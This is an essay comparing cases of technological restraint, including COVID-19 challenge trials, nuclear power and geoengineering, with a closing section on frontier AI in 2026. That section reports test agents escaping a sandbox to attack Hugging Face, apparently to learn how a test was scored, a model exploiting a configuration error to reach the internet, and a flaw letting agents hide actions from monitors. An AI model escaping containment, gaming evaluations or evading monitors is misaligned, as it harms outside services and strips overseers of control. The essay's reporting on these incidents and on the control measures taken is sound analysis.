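The case for challenge trials was strongest in the spring of 2020, when nobody knew how long ordinary trials would take. Researchers running an ordinary trial have to wait for enough people to fall ill. If they need *K* cases among *N* people on the placebo, and a fraction *r* of those people catch the disease each month, the wait in months is about

*t* = *K* / (*N* · *r*)

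Researchers who need 150 cases among 20,000 trial participants would wait six weeks if 1 in 200 fell ill each month, but fifteen months if lockdowns reduced this to 1 in 2,000. Even people otherwise sceptical of challenge trials accepted that they might be the best option if the virus became rare before the vaccines were ready.

The virus did not become rare, and governments removed much of the other delay. Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme announced in May, spent more than $18 billion on testing and manufacturing. Advocates had suggested using challenge trials to pick the most promising vaccines and to decide when companies should start mass production. The programme picked its vaccines without challenge trials and paid for production before anyone knew which vaccines worked.

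At a congressional hearing on 21 July, Pfizer and Moderna said they did not intend to run challenge trials. Six days later, both began enrolling people in phase 3 trials. They announced efficacy above 90 percent in November, and the FDA authorised both vaccines in December.

Johnson & Johnson was further behind and worried that infections would fall before it could finish its ordinary trial, so it paid for a laboratory strain of the virus in collaboration with Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands. But the trial enrolled 45,000 people in under three months, and the FDA authorised the vaccine in February 2021, before the strain was ready.

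The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also prepared with little enthusiasm. Matthew Memoli, who had run its influenza challenge trials, raised the idea in early March 2020. The agency did not announce a contract to manufacture the virus until August, when Anthony Fauci, the head of its infectious disease institute, called challenge trials a "Plan C or D". The strain arrived after the first vaccines had been authorised, and Memoli's team never carried out its plan.

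### The British trials

Britain did not start earlier, but it was more determined. In May 2020 Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who chaired the government's Vaccine Taskforce, asked the respiratory disease specialist Garth Rapeport to explore the idea of challenge trials. Researchers at Imperial College London and hVIVO, a company that specialises in such trials, prepared through the summer without knowing whether the government would support them. In October the government announced £33.6 million in funding.

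The national research authority set up a special ethics committee of 18 people, six of them lay members. The authority included some people who had never worked on challenge trials so that the committee would not be biased in favour of the method. The committee reviewed the screening of volunteers separately from the infection itself. It approved the screening in December 2020 and the infection in February 2021, and the researchers began infecting volunteers in March.

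*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which researchers put drops containing a very small dose of the original virus into the noses of 36 healthy volunteers. The volunteers were aged 18 to 30 and had no known history of infection or vaccination. They stayed in quarantine for at least 17 days and received up to £4,565. Two turned out to have developed antibodies just before the trial, so the researchers excluded them from the results.

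| Outcome | Number of volunteers |
|---|---|
| Given the virus | 36 |
| Included in the results | 34 |
| Infected | 18 (53%) |
| Infected without symptoms | 1 |
| Infected with mild illness | 17 |
| Sent to hospital or given oxygen | 0 |

Nearly all the infected volunteers lost some or all of their sense of smell (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*). It had recovered or greatly improved in all of them within six months.

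The researchers wanted a dose that would infect at least half the volunteers, and the first dose they tried did so. This was only the first part of the plan that Eyal and colleagues had proposed, and it did not involve a vaccine. The trial showed how infection develops from the moment of exposure and how soon rapid home tests detect it, which influenced British advice on how often to test.

Oxford researchers then tried to reinfect people who had already had COVID-19, because few people without immunity were left to study by then. *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* (Jackson, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team gave 36 volunteers the same strain, raising the dose in steps to 10,000 times the starting amount. Five volunteers had brief infections, but none had a sustained infection or a serious adverse event. After going home, 14 of the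 36 caught the newer omicron variant.

The volunteers were so well protected against the old strain that it could not be used to compare vaccines. Researchers have to manufacture a challenge strain months before they can use it, and in this pandemic both the virus and people's immunity changed faster than that.

### Objections and replies

Much of the ethical debate was about treatment, because doctors had no reliable way to rescue a volunteer who became seriously ill. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* contrasts this with typhoid, which can be treated with antibiotics. Ethicists disagreed about whether the lack of a treatment ruled out a trial. Researchers had long infected people with common colds, which also have no cure but rarely kill. The British team reduced the risk by choosing young volunteers and giving six of the first ones the antiviral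 drug remdesivir before they could become seriously ill. The Oxford team had antibody treatment ready, and later an antiviral pill, but no volunteer became ill enough to need them.

Choosing young volunteers made the trial safer but less informative about old people, who were far more likely to die of COVID-19. Eyal and colleagues planned to measure immune responses in the elderly during the safety study and compare them with those of the protected volunteers. This plan depended on knowing which immune response to measure and how much of it was enough, which scientists did not know in 2020, although a challenge trial might have helped them find out.

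Some critics doubted that anyone could consent to a risk that doctors did not yet understand. Eyal and colleagues proposed testing volunteers repeatedly on what they had been told, and pointed out that the news had made everyone aware of the danger. But researchers can't tell volunteers about effects that nobody has discovered, and doctors recognised long COVID, in which symptoms last for months, only after the trials had been proposed. Defenders can reply that people may knowingly accept uncertainty, as they do when they join the first human trial of a new drug.

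The British results give some support to both sides. Trender and colleagues gave the volunteers 11 computerised tests of memory, reaction time and reasoning before exposure to the virus and for a year afterwards. Relative to their own earlier scores, infected volunteers did slightly worse than uninfected volunteers, and the gap was still there after a year. None of them reported lasting problems with their thinking. With 18 people in one group and 16 in the other, the size and practical importance of the effect are uncertain. But nobody could have described this lasting change to the volunteers with any confidence when they signed up.

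Opponents also feared that a death would damage public trust in vaccines. A WHO advisory group warned of this, and others cited Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene therapy study. Eyal (2022), in *Research ethics and public trust in vaccines*, replied that those raising this concern had offered almost no evidence for it. Living organ donors sometimes die after operations done for someone else's benefit, and this has not caused widespread distrust of medicine. He added that the British trial had hardly destroyed confidence in vaccines. That is true, but nobody in the trial was seriously harmed, so it can't show how people would have reacted to a death.

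The case for taking these risks rested on the benefit to others. Evans (2020) argued in *Human Infection Challenge Studies* that this benefit counts only if there is good reason to expect that companies will develop the vaccine and people will receive it. Rosenheck doubts that a faster trial would have helped poor countries much, since rich ones had bought most of the early doses. She thinks other uses of challenge trials might have helped them more, such as testing whether smaller doses worked. If half a dose had protected people nearly as well, the same factories could have supplied twice as many people. Neither the NIH nor Johnson & Johnson was interested in using challenge trials for this.

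### What the delay cost

AI Impacts estimates the cost of not running challenge trials sooner in two ways. It starts with a figure of $10 trillion to $22 trillion for what the pandemic cost the United States, including 1.1 to 1.4 million deaths. It spreads this evenly over 25 months and assumes that a two-month challenge trial could have replaced the four-month phase 3 trials, ending the pandemic two months sooner:

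$10 trillion × 2 / 25 = $0.8 trillion

$22 trillion × 2 / 25 ≈ $1.8 trillion

The same calculation gives about 100,000 deaths. The second method compares the number of Americans who died of COVID-19 in the year before vaccines were widely available (540,000) with the number who died in the year after (430,000). The difference is roughly 10,000 deaths a month, so having vaccines two months earlier would have saved about 20,000 lives.

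AI Impacts also considers a saving of six months, and a published estimate is one to eight months. The table shows the results of both methods for each figure.

| Months saved | Cost avoided, spread evenly | Deaths avoided, spread evenly | Deaths avoided, comparing years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.4–0.9 trillion | 44,000–56,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | $0.8–1.8 trillion | 90,000–110,000 | 20,000 |
| 6 | $2.4–5.3 trillion | 260,000–340,000 | 60,000 |
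| 8 | $3.2–7.0 trillion | 350,000–450,000 | 80,000 |

The first method treats a vaccine as if it ended the pandemic, but hundreds of thousands of Americans died after vaccines became available. It also spreads out the cost of the first lockdowns, which no vaccine could have prevented. The second method avoids these mistakes but has its own problem, because more contagious variants appeared in the second year and people took fewer precautions. AI Impacts considers both results underestimates, partly because vaccines became widely available just after the worst winter of the pandemic. An earlier supply could have saved more than 10,000 people a month that winter, so the benefit depends mostly on how many months earlier vaccines would have arrived and in how many doses.

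**Preparation.** To save two months, researchers would have needed a tested strain and dose by the end of July 2020. AI Impacts thinks the usual 12 to 18 months of preparation could be cut to as few as 8, but even then work would have had to start in November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. Britain made a serious effort and still took ten months from Bingham's request to the first infection, then four more to complete the trial that established the dose. Some advocates thought a few months of preparation would be enough in an emergency.

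**Safety.** Even if everything had been ready, the large safety study would still have been necessary. The challenge trial itself might have taken about six weeks, with three weeks between Pfizer's two doses, one for immunity to develop and two for observation. But in October 2020 the FDA told companies that it wanted at least half the people in their trials to have been followed for two months after their last dose. If Pfizer had given 3,000 people their first dose on 27 July, they would have had the second on 17 August and reached two months on 17 October. Pfizer actually applied for authorisation on 20 November, so the saving would have been about five weeks, less the time it took to enrol those people. A regulator could have accepted a shorter follow-up, but only by taking more risk with a vaccine intended for hundreds of millions of healthy people.

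**Manufacturing.** Authorising a vaccine sooner helps only if there are doses to give. Pfizer had hoped to make 100 million doses in 2020 but halved that number because of supply chain problems. American companies were already producing vaccine at the government's expense before they had results, so an earlier result would have given them little more reason to hurry. People would have received the doses already in storage a few weeks sooner, but manufacturing would have remained the main limit for months.

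Pfizer and Moderna's decision to decline challenge trials made commercial sense, even if finishing earlier would have earned them billions more. A challenge trial would probably have been ready too late, and regulators might not have accepted its results in place of a phase 3 trial.

The bolder six-month scenario skips the preparation. Researchers would have exposed volunteers to people who were already sick, and had results by May 2020. AI Impacts calls this very speculative. BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, gave its first volunteer an experimental vaccine only on 23 April, and neither company had chosen a final dose. A saving of eight months is even less plausible, because it would put authorisation in April, less than four weeks after the first person received Moderna's vaccine. A saving that large makes sense only relative to the slower schedule that most experts expected at the time.

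A saving of a few weeks is therefore more realistic than two months, and even that would have required preparations that nobody had made. By the second method, those weeks would have saved perhaps 10,000 American lives, or somewhat more if the doses had reached nursing homes before the winter peak. That is still a great many people compared with a 3 percent chance of one volunteer dying, but it is about a tenth of the 100,000 deaths in the first estimate.

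Few people expected the first COVID-19 vaccines to work so well. If they had failed, or if infections had fallen too low for ordinary trials, challenge trials could have been far more valuable, because having a strain and dose already tested might have saved many months. The British programme cost about $45 million, one four-hundredth of what the United States spent on Operation Warp Speed. Critics of the NIH have a better argument when they say it prepared for challenge trials too late than when they blame it for the deaths of 2020.

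### Who held the trials back

AI Impacts attributes the delay mainly to ethics review boards and the FDA. Fear of blame may well make review boards cautious in general, but it explains little of this delay. In Rosenheck's account, no board refused a COVID-19 challenge trial, and the one British committee that considered such trials approved two. Companies and research agencies had mostly decided against the trials before a board had to rule on them.

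The public did not oppose challenge trials either. Broockman and colleagues asked 5,920 people in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, New Zealand, Singapore, South Africa, Britain and the United States whether they preferred a challenge trial or a standard one. According to Eyal's essay, 75 percent preferred the challenge trial. Respondents recognised the risks but considered faster trials about as ethical as standard ones.

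The real choice was harder than the one in the survey, though. According to *Ethical acceptability of human challenge trials*, the survey presented challenge trials as certain to deliver a vaccine sooner and save hundreds of thousands of lives. Some respondents might have answered differently if told that the trial might save only a few weeks. The result still shows that most people did not regard deliberate infection as wrong in itself.

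The reluctance came from professionals and the institutions they worked for. When Memoli first suggested a challenge trial, Fauci and his staff were surprised and "had to sit down and think about it". NIH leaders then treated challenge trials as a last resort, to be used only if ordinary trials became impossible. That decision was partly a scientific judgement, and a good one by the summer. But it also meant preparation started late, and officials could then cite the long preparation as a reason not to go ahead.

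Companies also had reputations to protect, as one would expect if a norm was restraining them. Johnson & Johnson, already facing blame for its part in the American opioid crisis, could have suffered badly if a volunteer had died testing one of its products. The head of hVIVO's parent company told shareholders that its main commercial rival did not want the risk of working with COVID-19 and had "left the market open to us". hVIVO, a small company that specialised in infecting volunteers, had less to lose from disapproval, and the British government gave it money and political cover.

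Professional attitudes have since become more favourable, at least towards preparing for challenge trials. Singapore, which had lacked suitable quarantine rooms and clear rules during the pandemic, built a high-level isolation unit and began a challenge trial with the delta variant. The Pan American Health Organization has published *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of controlled human infection studies* for use in future emergencies. Regulators remain more cautious about relying on the results of such trials. At a dengue symposium in June 2025, officials from Europe and Australia said they would consider challenge data in an application, but that challenge trials could not yet replace large field trials of a dengue vaccine.

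## What the cases share and where they differ

German and Italian voters turned against reactors that many engineers considered safe. During the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, professionals held back human challenge trials, which most of the public accepted. The table compares all six cases. Several of the cost figures are rough, and they leave out any harm that restraint may have prevented.

| Case | Who could say no | Tool | Stage | Triggering event | Likely cost of restraint | Loosened since? |
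|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor geoengineering experiments | Funders, universities, site owners | Professional norm, permission to use a site | Research and testing | None | Data on particles and sprayers | Partly: Britain and Australia pay for outdoor work |
| Geoengineering deployment | Governments, American state legislatures | Non-binding UN decision, state bans | Use, and in some states research | None | Little so far, possibly very large by mid-century | No, but companies have raised money |
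| Nuclear power in the United States | Federal regulators, courts | Regulation and licences | Construction | Browns Ferry fire, Three Mile Island | Up to 20,000 lives a year around 2000, if reactors had replaced coal; researchers dispute the financial cost | Yes, since 2024, with few new reactors so far |
| Nuclear power in Germany, Italy and Austria | Parliaments, voters, German states and courts | Laws and referendums | Construction and use | Chernobyl and Fukushima, but no accident in Austria | €3–8 billion a year in Germany | Italy passed a law in 2026; German plants remain closed |
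| Ethics review of challenge trials | Review boards, medicines regulators | Approval of each trial | Testing | Willowbrook, Tuskegee | Unknown | Gradually: riskier diseases, more varied volunteers |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Companies, research agencies, regulators | Professional norm | Testing | None, though companies feared a volunteer's death | A few weeks, perhaps 10,000 American lives | Partly: some countries now prepare in advance |

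Stopping a technology took more effort the closer it was to use. A launch company could stop a balloon flight by withdrawing, whereas closing Germany's reactors took an act of parliament and €2.4 billion in compensation. Opponents who act early face fewer people with money or jobs at stake. But early restraint is harder to evaluate, because nobody finds out how well the technology would have worked.

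### Five claims about what makes restraint effective

Korzekwa thinks norms are strongest when they support enforceable rules. Ethics review fits this view best. A researcher who infected volunteers without a board's approval would break a rule and outrage colleagues who might not have objected to the trial itself. Make Sunsets faced no permit system, and it kept launching its balloons after scientists condemned them. The COVID-19 trials fit worst, because companies and the NIH held back before any board had ruled. Even so, they knew that regulators might not accept the results.

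A second claim is that a few scientists have the most influence while a technology is new. The best example is geoengineering research, which a small field avoided for decades until the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen helped make it respectable. But Crutzen weakened a norm, which is probably easier for one person than establishing one. European nuclear power fits the claim least well. Thousands of French scientists opposed the Messmer plan without stopping it, and Merkel closed reactors soon after her safety commission reported favourably on them. Official positions may also matter more than what most scientists believe. In his summary for AI Impacts, Korzekwa suspects that the public and policymakers can't always tell a regulator's stance from a scientific consensus.

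Small groups can stop single projects because a project needs everyone's consent, while its opponents need only one refusal. If *n* bodies must agree and each does so independently with probability *q*, the chance that the project goes ahead is

*q*^*n*

With *q* at 0.9, the chance that every body approves is 81 percent for two bodies and 35 percent for ten. Real bodies influence one another, so these numbers are only illustrative. The outdoor geoengineering experiments fit this claim best. In the campaign for COVID-19 trials, the need for many approvals worked against supporters, and 38,000 volunteers and 15 Nobel laureates could not get a trial started in 2020. European nuclear power fits worst. Local protests succeeded at Wyhl and Plogoff, but much larger crowds failed at Brokdorf, and in France so few bodies had to agree that protesters had few approvals to block.

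Blocking the use of a technology also tends to slow its development. American nuclear power fits this claim best, though only since the 1980s, when its experienced builders began to retire. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that when democracies slowed construction after Chernobyl, utilities ran old reactors past their planned retirement dates. Such plants are more likely to have accidents, so restraint meant to make nuclear power safer may have made the existing plants more dangerous. Geoengineering deployment fits the claim about development worst, because investors have put $75 million into Stardust even though nobody has used the technology at scale. Korzekwa is unsure whether a lack of challenge trials has made researchers worse at running them. The COVID-19 case suggests that it may have, since the British team relied on a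 company that already ran such trials commercially.

Finally, norms are mostly local. European nuclear power fits this pattern best, since reactors are far more acceptable in France than in Italy. Attitudes also vary within countries. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compared American states and found that nuclear plants cost more to build where politics was more environmentalist, while coal plants did not. The same federal regulator oversaw all the nuclear plants, so some of the difference probably came from local opposition, though the evidence is only suggestive. Geoengineering deployment fits the pattern worst, since no country has tried it. Climate scientists work in an international community, so their disapproval spreads across borders more easily than local opposition to a nuclear plant.

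### Do accidents cause restraint?

Korzekwa's doubt about Tuskegee applies to nuclear accidents too. Fukushima may have turned people against reactors, or it may only have given existing opponents a memorable example. He points out that both could be true and doesn't know how to separate them, though research on nuclear accidents has made some progress.

The physical damage from a nuclear accident explains surprisingly little of the policy response. In 1961 an accident at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, killed three operators, but few people remember it. The much better known accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody. The 1957 explosion of a waste tank at Kyshtym, a Soviet military site, rates a 6 on the international seven-level scale, compared with 5 for Three Mile Island, but Soviet secrecy kept it out of the news. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016),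 a working paper by the economist Zsuzsanna Csereklyei, concludes that severity is often not the main influence on policy. She mentions news coverage, a confused evacuation order, and the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, two weeks before Three Mile Island.

The psychologist Paul Slovic gave a more general explanation in *Perception of risk* (1987). People judge a hazard by more than the number of deaths they expect, and they fear it more if it is unfamiliar, out of their control and potentially catastrophic. They also treat some accidents as signals. A train crash can kill many people without changing anyone's view of trains, whereas a small reactor accident suggests that experts have misjudged the danger and that something worse may follow. The signal is stronger if people blame incompetent management. This reaction can be rational, because people have good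 reason to trust the next estimate less if two reactors have melted down after engineers called such events nearly impossible.

How fear after an accident affects policy depends partly on who has the authority to respond. The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing events" for sudden disasters that draw attention to a problem and prompt demands for action. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, found that the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over laws on cleaning up spills. Three Mile Island had less concrete results because politics was already polarised over nuclear power. Costly rule changes did follow the accident, but the NRC could make them without waiting for Congress. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, adds that interest groups often compete after a disaster, some trying to widen the issue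 and others to contain it.

Makarin and colleagues tried to measure the effect of Chernobyl. They used data on 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear plant and estimated

*y*ᵢₜ = *β* · *P*ₜ + *Γ* · *X*ᵢₜ + *γ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *y* is the change in the number of working reactors in country *i* in year *t*. *P* is 1 after Chernobyl and 0 before, *X* stands for other influences such as income, *γ* allows for lasting differences between countries, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is *β*, which was about −1.0 in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 and −0.3 in the other 19 when the economists allowed each country its own long-term trend. After Chernobyl, the average democracy added about one fewer reactor a year than expected from its earlier record.

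This probably exaggerates the accident's effect. A reactor that opened in 1988 had been ordered many years before, so slower growth in the late 1980s partly reflects the collapse of orders in the 1970s. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a commentary on the study, credits Chernobyl with ending reactor construction in the United States, but American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978. The oil price also crashed in 1986, which made other fuels more attractive just when *P* changes from 0 to 1. These problems also make the study's estimate that the world lost 318 million years of life to additional air pollution very uncertain, and Makarin and colleagues warn against taking it literally.

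Construction starts are a better measure because they come sooner after the decision to build. In *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (2014), Csereklyei used data on starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She found that Chernobyl reduced starts worldwide, but Three Mile Island and a 1969 accident at Lucens in Switzerland did not. Chernobyl worsened a decline in starts that had begun in 1977.

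The clearest evidence that an accident can create opposition comes from Sweden, where rain deposited much more of Chernobyl's fallout on some municipalities than on others. *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compared contamination with election results, adjusting for earlier attitudes to nuclear power. Voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to choose the Greens, who entered parliament in 1988. Falling oil prices can't explain this difference, since they affected the whole country. Surveys also showed that opposition to nuclear power grew in the contaminated areas, mainly among people who followed local news closely, so news coverage apparently contributed to the accident's effect.

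There is also good evidence that opponents of nuclear power made use of the Chernobyl accident. Makarin and colleagues matched donations from fossil fuel companies to the votes of US Congress members on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely than others to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards they were less likely to, especially when the vote was close. Donations also rose, and newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising printed more articles against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but showed no greater interest in other questions of public safety.

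The American results are correlations, so companies may have given money to politicians who were already changing their minds. The commentator at Marginal Revolution also found the lobbying unremarkable, calling it "just how democracy works". But coal companies had lobbied against nuclear power since at least the 1960s, and their donations seem to have started influencing votes only after Chernobyl. If the accident had been only a pretext, it should not have made the same lobbying more effective.

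### The same accident, different decisions

Countries responded differently to Chernobyl, which suggests that accidents alone do not determine policy. Italy closed its plants, while France finished the reactors it was building. Sweden received heavy fallout but kept most of its reactors running.

The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* describes huge protests in 1989 in Ukraine, where the accident happened, at a time when people associated nuclear power with Soviet rule. After independence the country badly needed electricity, and the movement faded during the economic crisis of the 1990s. Reactors later supplied more than half of Ukraine's power. In the Philippines, by contrast, association with a hated government seems to have ended nuclear power. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes the Bataan plant as a symbol of corruption under the dictator Ferdinand Marcos.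 He fell from power in February 1986, and his successors shelved the plant two months later. Because this was at about the time of Chernobyl, someone looking only at the dates might attribute the decision entirely to the accident.

Responses to Fukushima varied just as much. Germany closed eight reactors within months, while France closed none. Japan shut down all its surviving reactors but has since restarted more than a dozen. Germany had a strong Green party and a state election two weeks after the accident, but having coal to burn instead may have mattered as much as the politics. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) found that nuclear growth slowed more in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. Italy doesn't fit this pattern, since it had little coal or oil of its own, but it could import French electricity.

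Restraint does not require an accident either. Protesters occupied the planned nuclear plant site at Wyhl in 1975, and Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf plant in 1978, both before the Three Mile Island accident. Solar geoengineering has been restrained although it has never had an accident. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age*, which argues for building more reactors, also describes protests over health and the environment that accidents later fuelled.

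The two explanations work best together. Opponents organise, and an accident then wins them support they could not have gained by argument alone. Without Fukushima, Merkel would probably have kept the extension of reactor lifetimes she had just granted. But she might have only ordered safety checks and left most of the reactors open, as France did, if Germany had not had a strong anti-nuclear movement. Medical research followed a similar course. Review committees already existed when the Tuskegee scandal helped reformers make them a legal requirement.

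People may also hold back because they fear an accident that hasn't happened. No volunteer had died in a COVID-19 challenge trial when companies declined to run one, but the companies could foresee the bad publicity a death would bring. This kind of fear is hard to study because no event marks when it began.

### The value capture objection

Korzekwa's main doubt about his own conclusions is that the actors who held back may not have given up much. Suppose a technology is worth *V* in total and the actor who decides would receive a share *s* of that. Going ahead would also cost the actor *k*, which includes money, legal trouble and damage to its reputation. A self-interested actor goes ahead if

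*s* · *V* > *k*

If it holds back, we learn only that *k* was at least as large as *s* · *V*. Even when a technology is worth trillions to the world, *s* may be so small that nobody had much incentive to pursue it.

Solar geoengineering is the extreme example. The estimates from AI Impacts imply that *s* is only 0.1 to 1 percent for a large country acting alone, so quite mild disapproval could stop it.

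American utilities also had less at stake than the national figures suggest. Most were local monopolies, and state officials set their prices to cover costs plus a return on investment, so cheaper reactors would mainly have lowered customers' bills. It is harder to judge how much vaccine companies had at stake. Governments had ordered doses in advance, so a company that finished a few weeks early would mostly have received the same money sooner, unless its lead won it orders from a rival.

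Korzekwa finds the objection inconclusive. Drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials, so they would value a faster method. Governments pay for solar power and obesity research because they want cleaner air and healthier citizens, even though the treasury receives little of the benefit. By this reasoning, Germany did resist something it valued, because it closed reactors that produced very little pollution or emissions while spending heavily on renewable energy to reduce both. But politicians may get more credit for a visible new wind farm than for the deaths an old reactor prevents.

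To find out whether rules can hold back people who want to proceed, we should look at what those people gave up, even if somebody else made the decision. An ethics review board gains nothing from a trial, so refusing one takes no self-denial, but the researcher who wanted the trial does have something to lose and usually obeys. Judged this way, the objection is much weaker for Germany. The reactors' owners lost billions, fought the decision in court and still closed the plants. The government also gave up part of a nuclear fuel tax that it had expected to raise about €2.3 billion a year.

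### How strong each case is

The table ranks the cases by how well they show that a norm or rule held back someone who would otherwise have gone ahead and gained.

| Rank | Case | Would people have gone ahead without the norm or rule? | Did those who held back stand to gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear power in Germany, Italy and Austria | Yes in Germany and Austria, less clearly in Italy | Yes: owners lost billions, and voters gave up electricity |
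| 2 | Outdoor geoengineering experiments | Yes, for at least part of each project | A little: publications and careers |
| 3 | Nuclear power in the United States | Partly, since demand for new plants had already collapsed | Partly: customers and the public would have gained most |
| 4 | Ethics review of challenge trials | Probably in some cases, but nobody has counted them | Researchers and companies did, boards did not |
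| 5 | COVID-19 challenge trials | Perhaps, but with only a few weeks to gain | Doubtful for companies |
| 6 | Geoengineering deployment | Probably not yet | Very little for a country acting alone |

Austria may be the best single example. The reactor was finished, so most of the money was already spent, and the voters would have used the electricity themselves, so the value capture objection hardly applies. Their motives are less clear, because some voted mainly to get rid of Kreisky. Mixed motives are common in such decisions. In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas attributes only a few of the many cases he collected to treaties, public pressure or concern about risks, and others to infighting or political instability.

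The order of the second and third cases is debatable. The reasons the experiments stopped are fairly clear, but very little was at stake. Far more was at stake in American nuclear power, but slow demand, high interest rates and regulation all acted at once, so the effect of regulation is harder to isolate. Someone who cares more about high stakes than clear causes could reasonably swap the two.

The order would change more under a strict reading of AI Impacts' own definition, which counts only concern for other people. European nuclear power would drop because many voters feared for themselves. Ethics review would move up because boards exist to protect volunteers they don't know.

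## Norms and rules on frontier AI in 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. A company trains a model on many thousands of chips, tests it, and releases it, usually as a paid online service. In 2026 some companies paused part of their training, and the American government blocked two finished models for almost three weeks. Many towns also tried to keep out data centres, the buildings that house the chips.

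### Promises to slow down

Restraint in frontier AI, as in geoengineering research, depends heavily on what a small community of experts expects of its members. Anthropic had pledged in writing to pause development, including both training and release, if its safeguards were inadequate. Only Anthropic could enforce the pledge, and the company removed it in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

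In July, employees across the industry published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for a way to slow down together. It had 1,134 signatures at publication, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wanted Washington to help other countries develop technical methods and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a pause. Signing the letter therefore did not commit anyone to train or release models more slowly.

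Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, the game Bicchieri uses to explain norms. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. Anthropic's February decision fits this description. The letter may have helped by showing employees and executives how many of their rivals shared their concern, but for a norm to exist, they would also have to expect those rivals to hold back.

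Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to get closer to that in September. In Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, he had complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. His new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them.
2. The industry would coordinate how fast it advances.
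3. Governments would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match the commitment, and xAI's Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

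Evaluators inside a company can examine training as well as finished models, but they can't stop either unless the company lets them. The second step would slow development directly, and it is the one that no company can take alone. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

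### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

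OpenAI immediately stopped some of its internal work with models that could run code or reach the internet. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until late August.

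OpenAI cited two reasons for slowing down, the attack and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking abilities, the highest level in its own safety framework. It began releasing Astra to selected customers about two weeks after the announcement, with restrictions on the model's hacking abilities.

The attack changed how OpenAI trains models more lastingly than it changed the schedule. The company now

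- isolates code written by its models from the internet and from other internal systems,
- monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools, and
- tells staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a considerable amount for a company short of chips, and no law required the monitoring.

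In September, despite the new protections, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. They found several ways out, which the company says it has closed.

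Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since July.

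Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, because in tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. This is a clearer case of restraint than the training pauses, since the model existed and OpenAI could have sold access to it. But the company also had selfish reasons to hold back, because if a customer's agent attacks somebody else's computers, both the customer and the victim may sue.

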